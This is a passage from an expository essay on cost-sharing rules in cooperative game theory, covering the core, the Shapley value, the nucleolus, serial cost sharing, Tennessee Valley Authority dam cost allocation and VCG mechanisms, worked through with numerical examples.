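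Young and colleagues give a similar example with seven users, in which savings grow quickly at first and then more slowly as more users join. All seven together save 63, an average of 9 each. However they divide this, at least one group of five gets 45 or less, but that group could save 48 on its own.

The *least core* is a way of choosing charges in such cases. It assumes a hypothetical tax on any coalition that breaks away. The tax is the same for every coalition, and is the smallest that allows at least one division in which no coalition would gain by leaving. For the travellers, the tax is a third of a euro. Each traveller pays 0.67, so each pair pays 1.33, which is the price of its ticket plus the tax. If the waterworks cost 19 million, the tax is a third of a million, and the towns pay 4.67, 5.67 and 8.67 million.

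This seems to me a good answer to the strategic problem in cases like these, because setting up a rival project usually costs something. If A and B would spend more than a third of a million on new plans and permits, they have no reason to leave. It answers the fairness objection less well. A and B still pay more than their stand-alone cost and C still pays less than the cost it adds, although the least core makes the largest overpayment as small as possible.

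### When the Shapley value passes

The definition of the Shapley value doesn't require that each group pay at most its stand-alone cost. But Shapley showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), published in 1971 as *Cores of Convex Games*, that the Shapley value is always in the core if costs are submodular, which is why it satisfies the core conditions for the waterworks.

To prove this, suppose the participants arrive in some order and each pays the cost it adds on arrival. When a member of any coalition S arrives, it joins the earlier members of S and perhaps some outsiders. Because costs are submodular, removing the outsiders cannot lower the member's marginal cost. So the members of S together pay no more than they would if they arrived in the same order without outsiders, in which case their marginal costs would add up to c(S). This holds for every order, and the Shapley value charges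 each participant its average over all orders, so S also pays at most c(S) under the Shapley value.

For example, B and C pay 4 and 6 million in the order A, B, C, for a total of 10 million. Without A, they would have paid 8 and 6 million, for a total of 14 million, which is their stand-alone cost.

By the same argument, a submodular cost function always has a nonempty core. *Cores of Convex Games* shows that the charges from the different orders are the corners of the core. The waterworks has six orders but only five corners, because two orders give the same charges. The Shapley value is the average of the corners, with the shared one counted twice, so it lies well inside the core.

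Submodularity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be in the core. Inarra and Usategui (1993) found two broader classes of games in which it still is. We can see how far costs can depart from submodularity before the Shapley value leaves the core by raising the cost of the joint waterworks and keeping all other costs the same.

| Cost of the joint waterworks (millions) | Are costs submodular? | Is the Shapley value in the core? | Is the core non-empty? |
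| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 to 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 16, up to 18.25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 18.25, up to 18.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Above 18.5, up to 20 | No | No | No |

In the third row, acceptable charges exist, but the Shapley value does not produce them. At 18.4 million, for instance, it charges A and B a combined 10.1 million.

### A customer who pays nothing

The miss can be much larger. *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility* (Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi, 2026) studies customers who can share a service, such as a truck to a port, if their acceptable times overlap. Each departure costs F, however many customers use it. In one example, customer 2 can travel with customer 1 or customer 3, but 1 and 3 have no time in common. Serving any one customer, the pair 1–2 or the pair 2–3 therefore costs F. Serving the pair 1–3 or all three customers costs 2F.

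Customers 1 and 2 may pay at most F together, so customer 3 must pay at least F. By the same reasoning, customer 1 must pay at least F. The only charges in the core are therefore (F, 0, F).

Under the Shapley value, customer 2 pays F in the third of the orders where it arrives first, and nothing in the rest. The charges are (5F/6, F/3, 5F/6), so customers 1 and 2 together pay 7F/6 for a truck they could have hired for F. Costs aren't submodular here, because customer 3 adds nothing to the cost of serving customer 2 alone but adds F to the cost of serving customers 1 and 2 together. Young and colleagues found that the Shapley value also overcharged a group in their Swedish water project.

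The argument for the core is that two trucks have to run anyway, and customer 2 takes a place that would otherwise be empty. If customer 2 paid something to travel with customer 1, customer 3 could offer it a better deal, and the bidding would continue until the price was zero. But customer 2 gets the same service as the others and would have to pay F without them, so it seems odd that it should contribute nothing just because it is flexible. I don't think the cost function can settle which answer is fairer, but it does show that anyone who wants customer 2 to pay must accept that some pair will overpay.

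### The nucleolus

Most cores have the opposite problem of allowing too many divisions. The Bonn notes describe five friends who can buy single train tickets for 2 euros each or a group ticket for 5 euros. Paying 1 euro each is in the core, but so is having two friends pay 2 euros each, one pay 1 euro and two travel free, although nothing distinguishes the friends. One can reply that the core is meant to reject bad divisions rather than pick the best one, but the friends still have to choose a division.

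David Schmeidler's nucleolus, proposed in 1969, picks a single division by making the smallest saving of any coalition as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A coalition's saving is c(S) − p(S), which is negative if the coalition overpays. If the core is non-empty, some division gives every coalition a saving of at least zero, so the nucleolus does too and is therefore in the core. If the core is empty, the nucleolus is in the least core.

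For the waterworks, the saving of A and B is 10 − p(A) − p(B). Because the charges add up to 16, this equals p(C) − 6. The savings of the other two pairs are p(B) − 3 and p(A) − 2. These three savings always add up to 16 − 11 = 5, so the smallest can't be more than 5/3. It reaches 5/3 only if all three are equal, which gives

p(A) = 2 + 5/3 = 11/3, p(B) = 3 + 5/3 = 14/3 and p(C) = 6 + 5/3 = 23/3.

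The single towns save more than 5/3, so they don't change the answer.

| Coalition | Saving under the Shapley value | Saving under the nucleolus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| B | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| C | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| A and B | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| B and C | 1.50 | 1.67 |

The two rules give similar results here. A and C do well as a pair under the Shapley value, so the nucleolus charges them slightly more and B slightly less.

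The nucleolus has a consistency property of its own. Suppose C pays its 7.67 million and leaves A and B to divide the remaining 8.33 million. In the version of the renegotiation that Serrano describes, each town may still cooperate with C, provided that C pays exactly what was agreed. A's best alternative is to build with C for 13 − 7.67 = 5.33 million, since building alone would cost 6 million. B's best alternative costs 14 − 7.67 = 6.33 million. Together, these alternatives cost 3.33 million more than the two towns have to pay. If they split that saving equally, A pays 3.67 million and B pays 4.67 million, as before.

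A weakness of the nucleolus is that it compares coalitions' savings in dollars, whatever their size. One could instead compare savings per member, or relative to what each coalition would save by itself. Young and colleagues try all three in an example where cooperation saves 1.6 million dollars and no group without town B can save anything. The ordinary nucleolus gives B a third of the saving, the per-member version gives it half, and the proportional version gives it everything. All three stay in the core, so the case against overpaying is no reason to prefer one of them. The ordinary nucleolus also lacks cost monotonicity, since an increase in the total cost can reduce somebody's charge.

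### Hiding flexibility

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what each participant needs. If the operator has to ask, a participant might gain by appearing harder to serve. Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi show that this can happen under the nucleolus even with three customers.

In their example, the true charges under the nucleolus are (F, 0, F), the only ones in the core. Customers 1 and 3 then report shorter time windows than they really have. As a result, customer 1 no longer seems able to travel with customer 2, while customers 2 and 3 still overlap. Every core division now charges customer 1 the full F and splits another F between customers 2 and 3. Neither customer 1 nor the pair of customers 2 and 3 saves anything in these divisions, so the next smallest savings determine the nucleolus, which splits the second F equally. Customer 1 still pays F, customer 3's charge falls from F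 to F/2, and customer 2's rises from 0 to F/2.

A different core rule could prevent this particular trick. For three customers, Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi construct one that protects against any group of customers who shorten their windows. For four or more, they prove that no core rule can stop such groups from reducing their combined payment. In an example with five firms and trucks costing 100 each, the only core charges are (100, 0, 100, 0, 100). If firms 1, 3 and 5 shorten their windows in a certain way, the operator needs four trucks instead of three, and the only core charges become (100, 100, 0, 100, 100). The total cost rises by 100, but the three firms' combined bill falls from 300 to 200. Every core rule gives this result, because the core contains only one division in each case.

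The impossibility remains even if customers hide only a tiny part of their flexibility, and the problem gets worse as the number of customers grows. With 40 customers, any core rule lets some group cut its combined bill by about 5F or more.

If the operator can verify one end of each window, such as the time a load leaves the warehouse, a safe core rule exists for up to five customers. If that time is also the same for all customers, equal division is safe and in the core for any number of them. If customers can't coordinate, a simple rule works for any number. The operator repeatedly takes the unserved customer with the earliest deadline, sends a truck at that deadline and charges that customer the full F, while everyone else who fits on the truck travels free. No customer can gain by shortening its window alone, but the charges are about as unequal as they could be.

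### Joining one at a time

A division that no group wants to leave may still be hard to reach. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, asks whether participants in the random queue used to define the Shapley value would agree to join when called. In Lim's model, everyone has committed to joining eventually, but a participant who is called can let another participant who hasn't yet joined, chosen at random, go first.

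Nobody wants to accept the first place in the waterworks, because each expects to pay less by waiting once if everyone accepts after that. A would pay 6 million by accepting first and 2.25 million on average by waiting. The figures are 8 and 3.5 million for B, and 10 and 6.25 million for C.

Lim proves that this problem arises whenever costs are submodular, except in the trivial case where nobody's presence affects what anyone else adds to the cost. Under submodularity, participants add less to the total cost when they join later, which puts the Shapley value in the core but also makes participants prefer to wait.

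The problem is the timing of the payments, and refunds can fix it. Lim shows that any budget-balanced division can be reached without making it profitable to wait. One method is to agree in advance how each possible coalition would divide its cost, and to adjust everyone's payments whenever the coalition grows. Suppose the towns use the Shapley value for every coalition and join in the order A, B, C. A first pays 6 million. When B joins, it pays 6 million, of which 2 million goes back to A. When C joins, it pays 7.5 million, of which 0.5 million goes to A and 1 million to B. The final charges are 3.5, 5 and 7.5 million. They would be the same in any other order, so a town gains nothing by joining earlier or later.

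Some refund schemes change the final charges. Lim considers one in which existing members share equally whatever part of the new saving the newcomer does not receive, with payments otherwise as close as possible to marginal contributions. Suppose two participants save 1 by cooperating and a third adds nothing to the saving. The scheme makes all three willing to join when called, but it gives the third participant 1/12 of the saving. The other two keep 11/12 between them, although they could have had the whole saving by themselves, so the result is outside the core.

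## The case for equal, proportional and serial shares

To use the Shapley value or the nucleolus, the towns first need an estimate of what each possible group of them would pay for its own plant. Equal division requires only the total bill. Each town pays 5.33 million dollars, and the towns don't have to argue about what hypothetical plants would cost.

Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, point out that equal shares always cover the bill, treat all participants alike and never fall when the total cost rises. But equal shares ignore everything in the cost function except the total, which is why A and B overpay as a pair. A single participant can fare much worse. Suppose a fourth town, D, lies behind a mountain range and needs its own 2-million-dollar plant whatever the others do. The four towns' bill is then 18 million, and equal division charges D 4.5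 million.

One defence of equal shares is that a low stand-alone cost may only reflect luck, such as having a clean lake nearby, and so is no reason for a discount. This doesn't justify charging D an equal share, because D would be paying for a waterworks it can't use.

### Shares in proportion to something

If the three towns pay in proportion to their stand-alone costs, each town saves a third, and no group overpays in this case. But every participant gets the same percentage discount, even one that saves the others nothing. If D joined, it would pay 1.38 million dollars for its 2-million-dollar plant, and the other three towns would have to cover the rest.

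Planners often divide costs by population or water use instead of by benefits. Young and colleagues suggest that a crude stand-in for benefits may persuade people better than the benefits themselves, because the figures are harder to dispute. The Swedish municipalities chose population.

Dividing the cost by population was simple but unfair, at least on the researchers' own cost estimates. The group around Malmö would pay 34.22 million crowns, although it could supply itself for 20.81 million. The outlying group around Ängelholm would pay 10.13 million but add 17.36 million to the cost. Malmö has many people but also a cheap source of water, which population shares ignore. Dividing by water demand would still have charged Malmö's group 28.48 million. Young and colleagues find the choice of population unsurprising, since there wasn't enough information for a fairer method. That is a reasonable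 excuse for small errors, but the estimates would have to be very wrong to account for an overcharge of 64%.

### The most equal division in the core

Someone who cares about equality but accepts that no group should pay more than it would on its own could look for the most equal division in the core. Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, imagine people who believe in equality as a social goal but still act selfishly when they can get a better deal.

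The Lorenz criterion compares how equally divisions spread a cost. One division is more equal than another if the total of its largest charges is never higher, however many charges are counted in both, and is lower for at least one such count. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For the waterworks, the Shapley value has the smaller top charge (7.5 million against 7.67 million), but the nucleolus has the smaller total for the top two (12.33 million against 12.5 million).

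Dutta and Ray prove that when costs are submodular, one division in the core is more equal than all the others. In this division, each member of the coalition with the lowest cost per member pays that amount. If several coalitions tie, the largest is used. The same calculation then sets the shares of the remaining participants, using what they add to the cost.

Serving A and B together costs 5 million each, less than the average for any other group, including the 5.33 million each for all three towns. So A and B pay 5 million each, and C pays the 6 million it adds. If C paid less, the others would be subsidizing it, and the best way to divide the rest is equally between A and B. *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (Calleja, Llerena Garrés and Sudhölter, 2021) characterizes the rule partly by this feature, that the worst-off participants can't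 do better within the core.

The difficulty is deciding whether to equalize charges or savings. With charges of 5, 5 and 6 million, A saves 1 million, B saves 3 million and C saves 4 million. If we apply the same rule to savings instead, each town saves 2.67 million and the charges become 3.33, 5.33 and 7.33 million. Both divisions are in the core. The Shapley value gives the same charges whether we start from costs or savings. Dutta and Ray acknowledge that their rule lacks this kind of invariance because it compares how well off different people are.

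Dutta and Ray apply their solution to make what people have left after paying more equal. Suppose three people share a public good, such as a park. A park of size y costs y and is worth 2√y to each of them, so the best size is 9. Under the Shapley value, everyone pays 3. If their wealth is 100, 5 and 2, the poorest person can't pay that. Under the Dutta–Ray solution, they pay 5, 3 and 1 respectively.

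These charges are still regressive at the top, since the richest person pays 5% of their wealth and the poorest pays 50%. But the core allows nothing more progressive. The richest person gains 6 from the park and pays 5, and could get the same net gain of 1 by building a small park alone, so they would do better to leave if charged any more.

Without submodular costs, there may be no most equal division. Dutta and Ray require any breakaway group to follow the egalitarian rule too. Take the three truck customers from the previous section, where customer 2 can travel with either of the others and cooperation saves one truck, worth F. A breakaway pair would have to split that saving equally, so customer 2 must save more than F/2, or it could leave with one of the others. Any amount above F/2 prevents this, and the division is more equal the closer that amount is to F/2, but there is no smallest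 amount above F/2.

### Dams on the Tennessee River

Engineers have long used a compromise that starts with marginal costs and divides only the remainder in proportion. It grew out of a political problem at the Tennessee Valley Authority. The 1933 act that created the Authority required it to divide the cost of its dams among flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defence and power, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a later account of its costs and benefits. The Authority's electricity rates were supposed to be a yardstick for private utilities, and Time magazine reported an accusation that it was assigning too much of its costs to navigation and flood control to make its power look cheap. The Authority eventually published figures for its first three dams, which assigned 52% of the $94.1 million cost to power.

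Tijs and Driessen describe two methods that the Authority's engineers and economists considered in the 1930s. Both first charge each purpose its *separable cost*, which is the cost it adds when it joins last. The "equal charge" method then splits the remainder equally. The "alternative cost avoided" method splits it in proportion to each purpose's stand-alone cost minus its separable cost. The *separable costs–remaining benefits* method, which became common for reservoirs, modifies the second method by replacing the stand-alone cost with the benefit wherever the benefit is lower, because nobody would pay more than the service is worth.

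The separable costs of towns A, B and C are 2, 3 and 6 million, which leaves 5 million to divide. If the water is worth at least its stand-alone cost to each town, the remaining benefits are 6 − 2 = 4, 8 − 3 = 5 and 10 − 6 = 4 million. A and C each pay 4/13 of the 5 million and B pays 5/13. Each town also pays its separable cost, so the total charges are 3.54, 4.92 and 7.54 million. If the water were worth only 5 million to C, as in the earlier example, C's remaining benefit would be −1 million, and this method too would leave C out.

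| Rule | A | B | C | A and B together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 4.00 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 9.33 |
| Dutta–Ray, equalizing charges | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Dutta–Ray, equalizing savings | 3.33 | 5.33 | 7.33 | 8.67 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 3.54 | 4.92 | 7.54 | 8.46 |
| Equal charge | 3.67 | 4.67 | 7.67 | 8.33 |
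| Shapley value | 3.50 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 8.50 |

The equal charge method happens to match the nucleolus here, and the engineers' compromise comes within 0.08 million of the Shapley value for every town. For 18 municipalities, the compromise also needs only 37 estimates (18 stand-alone costs, the total, and 18 totals that each leave out one municipality), while the Shapley value needs 262,143.

By June 1945, the Authority's 16 multipurpose dams had cost 562.8 million dollars. The Authority could trace 217.1 million directly to individual purposes, which left 345.6 million of joint costs. For each purpose, it estimated how much spending a separate system would have justified and subtracted the purpose's direct costs. The results were 184 million for navigation, 180 million for flood control and 246 million for power, so it divided the joint costs 30:30:40.

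*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper on the first three dams, argues that even a large change in the division of common costs has a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total. The 1945 figures support this. Moving another 10% of the joint costs to power would have raised its share of the total from 47% to 54%. Still, that is 35 million dollars, which would have mattered to a utility that had to compete with the Authority's rates.

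More fundamentally, the method ignores every group of intermediate size. In the Swedish study, it charged three neighbouring groups 29.80 million crowns for water they could have supplied together for 27.26 million. The Shapley value overcharged the same coalition by only 0.43 million. Tijs and Driessen propose a variant, the cost gap method, which uses the costs of all coalitions to limit each participant's share of the remainder. For our three towns, it gives the same charges as the engineers' method. With four or more participants, even this variant can produce charges outside the core.

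### When users choose how much to take

So far, each participant's demand has been fixed. Now suppose that three users share one facility and choose how much of it to use. The total cost is q², where q is their total use. This might represent delay on a busy network link, where each extra unit of traffic slows all the others. Unlike the towns, these users raise each other's costs. If they demand 1, 2 and 3 units, the total cost is 36. Three separate facilities would cost only 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, but the users have to share because there is only one link.

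| Rule | Demands 1 | Demands 2 | Demands 3 | Total collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-cost pricing | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Serial cost sharing | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |
| Incremental cost sharing | 11 | 20 | 27 | 58 |

*Average-cost pricing* charges everyone the same price per unit, here 36/6 = 6. *Incremental cost sharing* charges each user the amount its use adds to the total cost, so the small user pays 36 − 25 = 11. When marginal costs rise, these incremental charges add up to more than the total cost.

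Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed the serial rule in *Serial Cost Sharing*. The small user pays a third of what the facility would cost if all three users demanded 1 unit, or 9/3 = 3. The middle user pays the same 3, plus half the extra cost of raising its own demand and the large user's to 2 units. Total use would then be 5, so the middle user pays 3 + (25 − 9)/2 = 11. The large user pays 11 plus the remaining cost, 36 − 25, for a total of 22.

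*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) connects these rules to ways of rationing a scarce good. Suppose the facility produces its 6 units little by little, and whoever receives each bit pays what it costs to produce. If users receive the output in proportion to their demands, they pay average cost. If those who still want more always receive equal amounts, they pay the serial charges. If users queue in random order and each takes everything they want in turn, their expected payments are the Shapley charges. With a cost of q², the Shapley charges are again 6, 12 and 18, so they match average-cost pricing in this example.

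### Who deserves protection from whom

The serial rule protects small users from large ones. Suppose the large user raises its demand from 3 to 10 units, and the total cost rises to 169. Under average-cost pricing, the small user's bill rises from 6 to 13, although its own demand hasn't changed. Under the serial rule, the small user still pays 3, the middle user still pays 11, and the large user pays the other 155.

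This seems fair if the large user is seen as causing the congestion. But the small user's unit takes up as much room as any other, and one could ask why it costs 3 when the large user's units cost more than 7 each. The serial rule also depends on who counts as one user. If the large user splits its demand among three accounts of 1 unit each, it pays 15 instead of 22, while the small user's bill rises from 3 to 5 and the middle user's from 11 to 16. Average-cost pricing gives users no reason to split their accounts. Harks and Miller (2011), in *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games*, note that average-cost pricing is the only rule that covers the cost exactly with a single price per unit. They regard a single price as indispensable in large networks because each link then has to send its users only one number.

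The protection also depends on rising marginal costs. Suppose instead that the facility has a fixed cost of 12 and each unit adds 1. Demands of 1, 2 and 3 units now cost 18 in total. The serial charges are 5, 6 and 7, while average-cost pricing would charge 3, 6 and 9. Under the serial rule, the small user no longer benefits when the large user's demand spreads the fixed cost over more units. *Decreasing serial cost sharing* (Hougaard and Østerdal, 2007) gives axioms for a variant by de Frutos that starts with the largest demand and works downwards.

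Average-cost pricing can also be justified axiomatically. Moulin and Shenker (1994), in *Average Cost Pricing Versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, derive it from additivity and the requirement that nobody pay less when the cost function rises. The serial rule fails the second condition. If the cost of 5 units rises from 25 to 27 and the costs of 3 and 6 units stay the same, the middle user's share rises from 11 to 12, but the large user's falls from 22 to 21.

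### What users do under the serial rule

Moulin and Shenker's strongest argument for the serial rule is that it always has exactly one Nash equilibrium when marginal costs rise and users have ordinary convex preferences, meaning roughly that each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the one before. No group of users can gain by departing from this equilibrium together, and users can find it by repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse than another choice whatever other users do. No other smooth rule has a unique equilibrium for all such preferences.

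To see how the ruling out works, suppose each unit is worth 6 to the small user, 10 to the middle user and 12 to the large user, and q units cost q² in total. Under the serial rule, a user taking x units pays at most 6x per unit for a small increase, whatever the others demand. So the users want at least 1, 1.67 and 2 units respectively. Once the small user knows that the others want at least 1.67 units, its price for a small increase is exactly 6x, and it stops at 1. The middle user can now work out that it should take 2 units, and the large user then takes 3.

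| | Small user takes | Middle user takes | Large user takes | Total value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial equilibrium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 26 |
| Average-cost equilibrium | 0 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 28.9 |
| Best possible | 0 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

Under average-cost pricing, the users take 7.33 units in total, which is too much, because part of the extra cost each one causes falls on the others. The price is also too high for the small user, who takes nothing. Under the serial rule, the users take 6 units in total, which is the right amount, but half goes to users who value it less than the large user does. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden show in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines* that the serial total is right for any strictly convex cost function if each user's value per unit is constant.

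They also show that average-cost pricing has a unique equilibrium when costs are quadratic and users measure value in money, as they do here. So uniqueness is no reason to prefer the serial rule in this case. The choice is between giving more to the small and middle users and producing a larger total surplus.

### How much surplus the rules lose

The example could be unusually good or bad for either rule, so *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing* (Moulin 2008) looks for the worst case over all preferences users could have. Moulin and later authors define the price of anarchy as the surplus in equilibrium divided by the largest possible surplus, where surplus is total value minus cost. The best possible ratio is 1 and, unlike with the cost ratio for network links, lower ratios are worse.

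For a cost of q² and n users, the worst score under average-cost pricing is 4/(n + 3). Under the serial rule, it is 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ... + 1/(2n − 1)), or about 2/ln(n) for large n. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden give a single proof of both results that also covers mixtures of the two rules. A router could use a mixture by randomly sending each packet to one of two queues.

| Users | Average-cost pricing | Serial rule | Best mixture |
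| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Average-cost pricing has the better guarantee for two or three users, and the serial rule has the better one for four or more. With 1,000 users, the guarantee is 0.004 for average-cost pricing and 0.23 for the serial rule. Mixing the two rules helps a little, but with many users the gain is hardly enough to justify running two queues.

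These are worst cases. Average-cost pricing can cause overuse even when users are identical. Harks and Miller prove a bound of 4n/(n + 1)² for n identical users, which is only 0.33 for ten. Under the serial rule, identical users lose nothing, because each pays the full marginal cost of its last unit. The rule's losses come entirely from differences between users, so it should do well where their needs are similar.

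The results for other cost functions are less complete. Harks and Miller show that average-cost pricing still guarantees 4/(n + 3) if the cost per unit is convex, and at least 1/n for any convex cost, even when users spread their demand over many links. For the serial rule with two users, Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden recover Moulin's guarantee when cost grows as a power of total use. The guarantee is 0.75 for quadratic costs and 0.71 for cubic costs, and it stays above one half for any higher power.

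Incremental cost sharing does best on this measure. When a user changes its demand, its gain or loss equals the change in total surplus, and Harks and Miller prove that every equilibrium is socially efficient. But they count any payment above cost as a transfer, not a loss. Moulin counts only what users keep after paying, so the extra 22 collected in our example would lower the method's score under his measure.

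Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden report that Moulin later avoided this problem for quadratic costs by allowing negative charges. With three users and a cost of q², one way is to refund each user twice the product of the other two users' demands. A user's refund doesn't depend on their own demand, so it doesn't change their incentives. For demands of 1, 2 and 3, the refunds are 12, 6 and 4, which add up to exactly the 22 collected above cost. The final charges of −1, 14 and 23 cover the cost of 36, but the smallest user receives 1 for using the facility and would have received 12 for demanding nothing.

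## The case for charges that guide people's choices

People who favour incremental cost sharing see a charge mainly as a price. A good price leads people to use a service only when it is worth more to them than it costs to provide. They think water bills and bridge tolls are a bad way to help the poor, and that governments should use taxes and transfers instead.

Hotelling made the best-known case for this view in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938). He argued that general welfare is greatest when everything sells at marginal cost, an argument he credited to the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. He therefore considered the toll bridges then reappearing around New York a step backwards. According to Ekelund, in *Jules Dupuit and the Early Theory of Marginal Cost Pricing*, economists have often misunderstood Dupuit's part in the theory.

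### Pricing at marginal cost

Suppose a bridge costs 12 dollars a day to keep open, plus 1 dollar for each crossing. Six travellers would each pay 3 dollars or more to cross, and two others would pay up to 2 dollars each. With a toll of 3 dollars, six people cross and the tolls exactly cover the cost of 18 dollars. The other two stay at home, although their crossings are worth 4 dollars in total and would cost only 2. With a toll of 1 dollar, everyone crosses and the total surplus is 2 dollars higher, but the tolls bring in only 8 dollars towards a cost of 20, leaving 12 dollars uncovered.

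The shortfall arises because average cost is falling, so an extra crossing costs less than the average. If average cost is rising, as on the congested link in the previous section, a price equal to marginal cost brings in more than the total cost.

Hotelling wanted to cut electricity and railway rates drastically and make up the lost revenue mainly from taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land. One objection is that taxes affect choices too, and an income tax can discourage work. The lower toll gains 2 dollars but requires 12 dollars of tax, so it does more harm than good if each dollar of tax causes more than 17 cents of damage elsewhere. A tax on land value largely avoids this problem, because owners can't respond by supplying less land. But people who never cross the bridge would still pay for those who do.

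An operator that sells several services and gets no subsidy can cover its costs with the least possible loss of surplus by charging *Ramsey prices*. Roughly speaking, these are furthest above marginal cost for the services whose customers cut back least when prices rise. As a result, the people with the fewest alternatives often pay the most.

The operator could also charge a joining fee and then 1 dollar per crossing. Members would face the right price for each crossing, but the fee can keep others out. If all eight travellers had to pay a fee of 1.50 dollars, the two who gain only 1 dollar from crossing would not join. Lower fees for those two would solve the problem, but the operator would have to know who they are.

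### Asking people what the service is worth

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, gets people to reveal this information. It builds on William Vickrey's 1961 auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to other decisions.

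Suppose that water from the joint works is worth 3 million dollars to A, 5.5 million to B and 9 million to C. The Shapley value would charge A 3.5 million, so A would refuse to join, although including it adds only 2 million to the cost. Under the VCG mechanism, each town first reports its value, and the mechanism then computes the surplus from every possible group.

| Towns served | Total value | Cost | Surplus |
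| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| B | 5.5 | 8 | −2.5 |
| C | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| A and B | 8.5 | 10 | −1.5 |
| A and C | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| B and C | 14.5 | 14 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 17.5 | 16 | 1.5 |

It then chooses the group with the largest surplus, here all three towns. For each town in that group, it works out the best surplus the others could achieve without it. Serving nobody is always an option, so this is never below zero. The difference between the two surpluses is the town's contribution, and the town keeps exactly that much:

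charge = reported value − (best surplus with the town − best surplus without it).

| Town | Reported value | Best surplus without it | Contribution | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

A's charge equals what it adds to the cost of serving B and C. B pays 4 million, although it adds only 3 million to the cost of serving A and C. Serving A and C alone would cost 1 million more than the water is worth to them, so without B the best plan would be to serve nobody, and B's charge includes that extra million.

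Lying doesn't help a town, because its report affects its charge only by determining whether it gets water. Given the other two reports, A gets water if it reports at least 2 million, and it then pays 2 million whatever it reported. If A reported 1.5 million, it would get no water and lose its gain of 1 million. If the water were really worth only 1 million to A, reporting 3 million would make A pay 2 million for it.

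In general, a town can do no better than report its real value. Whatever it reports, its gain is the surplus of the group the mechanism chooses, counting the town at its real value and the others at their reported values, minus the best surplus possible without the town. The town cannot change the second amount, so it wants the first to be as large as possible. An honest report makes the mechanism choose the group that achieves this.

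The charges add up to 13.5 million dollars, which leaves 2.5 million of the cost unpaid. The deficit would be larger if the towns valued water more. If water were worth 20 million to each town, each would pay only the cost it adds by joining last, for a total of 11 million. The deficit would then be 5 million, the maximum for this waterworks according to a formula that Moulin and Shenker derive.

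Moulin and Shenker also prove that, when costs are submodular, VCG never collects more than the cost. Any other truthful and socially efficient mechanism gives each user the same gain as VCG, as long as it never pays users and never makes them worse off than going without. So no other formula that meets these conditions can remove the deficit.

VCG sometimes collects nothing. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker (2001), in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, study broadcasts that travel through a network as a single copy until the routes to different viewers divide. Suppose 100 viewers are at the end of one link that costs 12 dollars, and the broadcast is worth 1 dollar to each of them. The broadcast would still be worth sending if any one viewer left, and adding that viewer back costs nothing. So everyone watches for free, and the network operator pays the 12 dollars.

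### Three properties that conflict

If the provider knew the towns' values, it could charge them 2.5, 5 and 8.5 million dollars. These charges cover the cost, leave each town half a million dollars better off and belong to the core. However, the provider doesn't know the values and has to ask the towns for them.

The impossibility theorem applies when each user's value can be any amount from zero upwards. For some cost functions, including very simple ones, no mechanism is truthful, budget-balanced and socially efficient for every combination of values. A mechanism may still have all three properties for some combinations. If cooperation saves nothing, charging each user their stand-alone cost achieves all three for every combination.

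Roughgarden and Sundararajan credit the result to Green, Kohlberg and Laffont and to a 1979 paper by Kevin Roberts. In *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem* (1976), Green, Kohlberg and Laffont report that, for decisions about public projects, Groves's mechanisms are the only truthful ones that always make the efficient decision, and that the payments in these mechanisms cannot always balance. They refer to a companion paper by Green and Laffont for a full proof of the second point.

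An example from Moulin and Shenker shows that, even with two users, charges that lead to efficient choices can fail to cover the cost. Serving either user alone costs 6, serving both costs 8, and the service is worth 5 to each, so serving both yields a surplus of 2. If the second user's value is 5, it is efficient to serve the first exactly when its value is at least 3. The first user's charge must therefore be 3. At a charge of 4, a user with a value of 3.50 would understate it to avoid paying. At a charge of 2, a user with a value of 2.50 would overstate it to get the service. The same argument applies to the second user, so together they pay 6 for a service that costs 8.

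Could the provider collect the missing 2 through extra fees that users owe whether or not they get the service? To keep users honest, each user's fee can depend only on what the other one reports. Now suppose that each value may be either 0 or 5:

- If both values are 5, the fees must add up to 2.
- If both are 0, nobody should get the service, so the fees must add up to 0.
- If one is 5 and the other is 0, again nobody should get the service, and the fees must add up to 0. This can happen in two ways.

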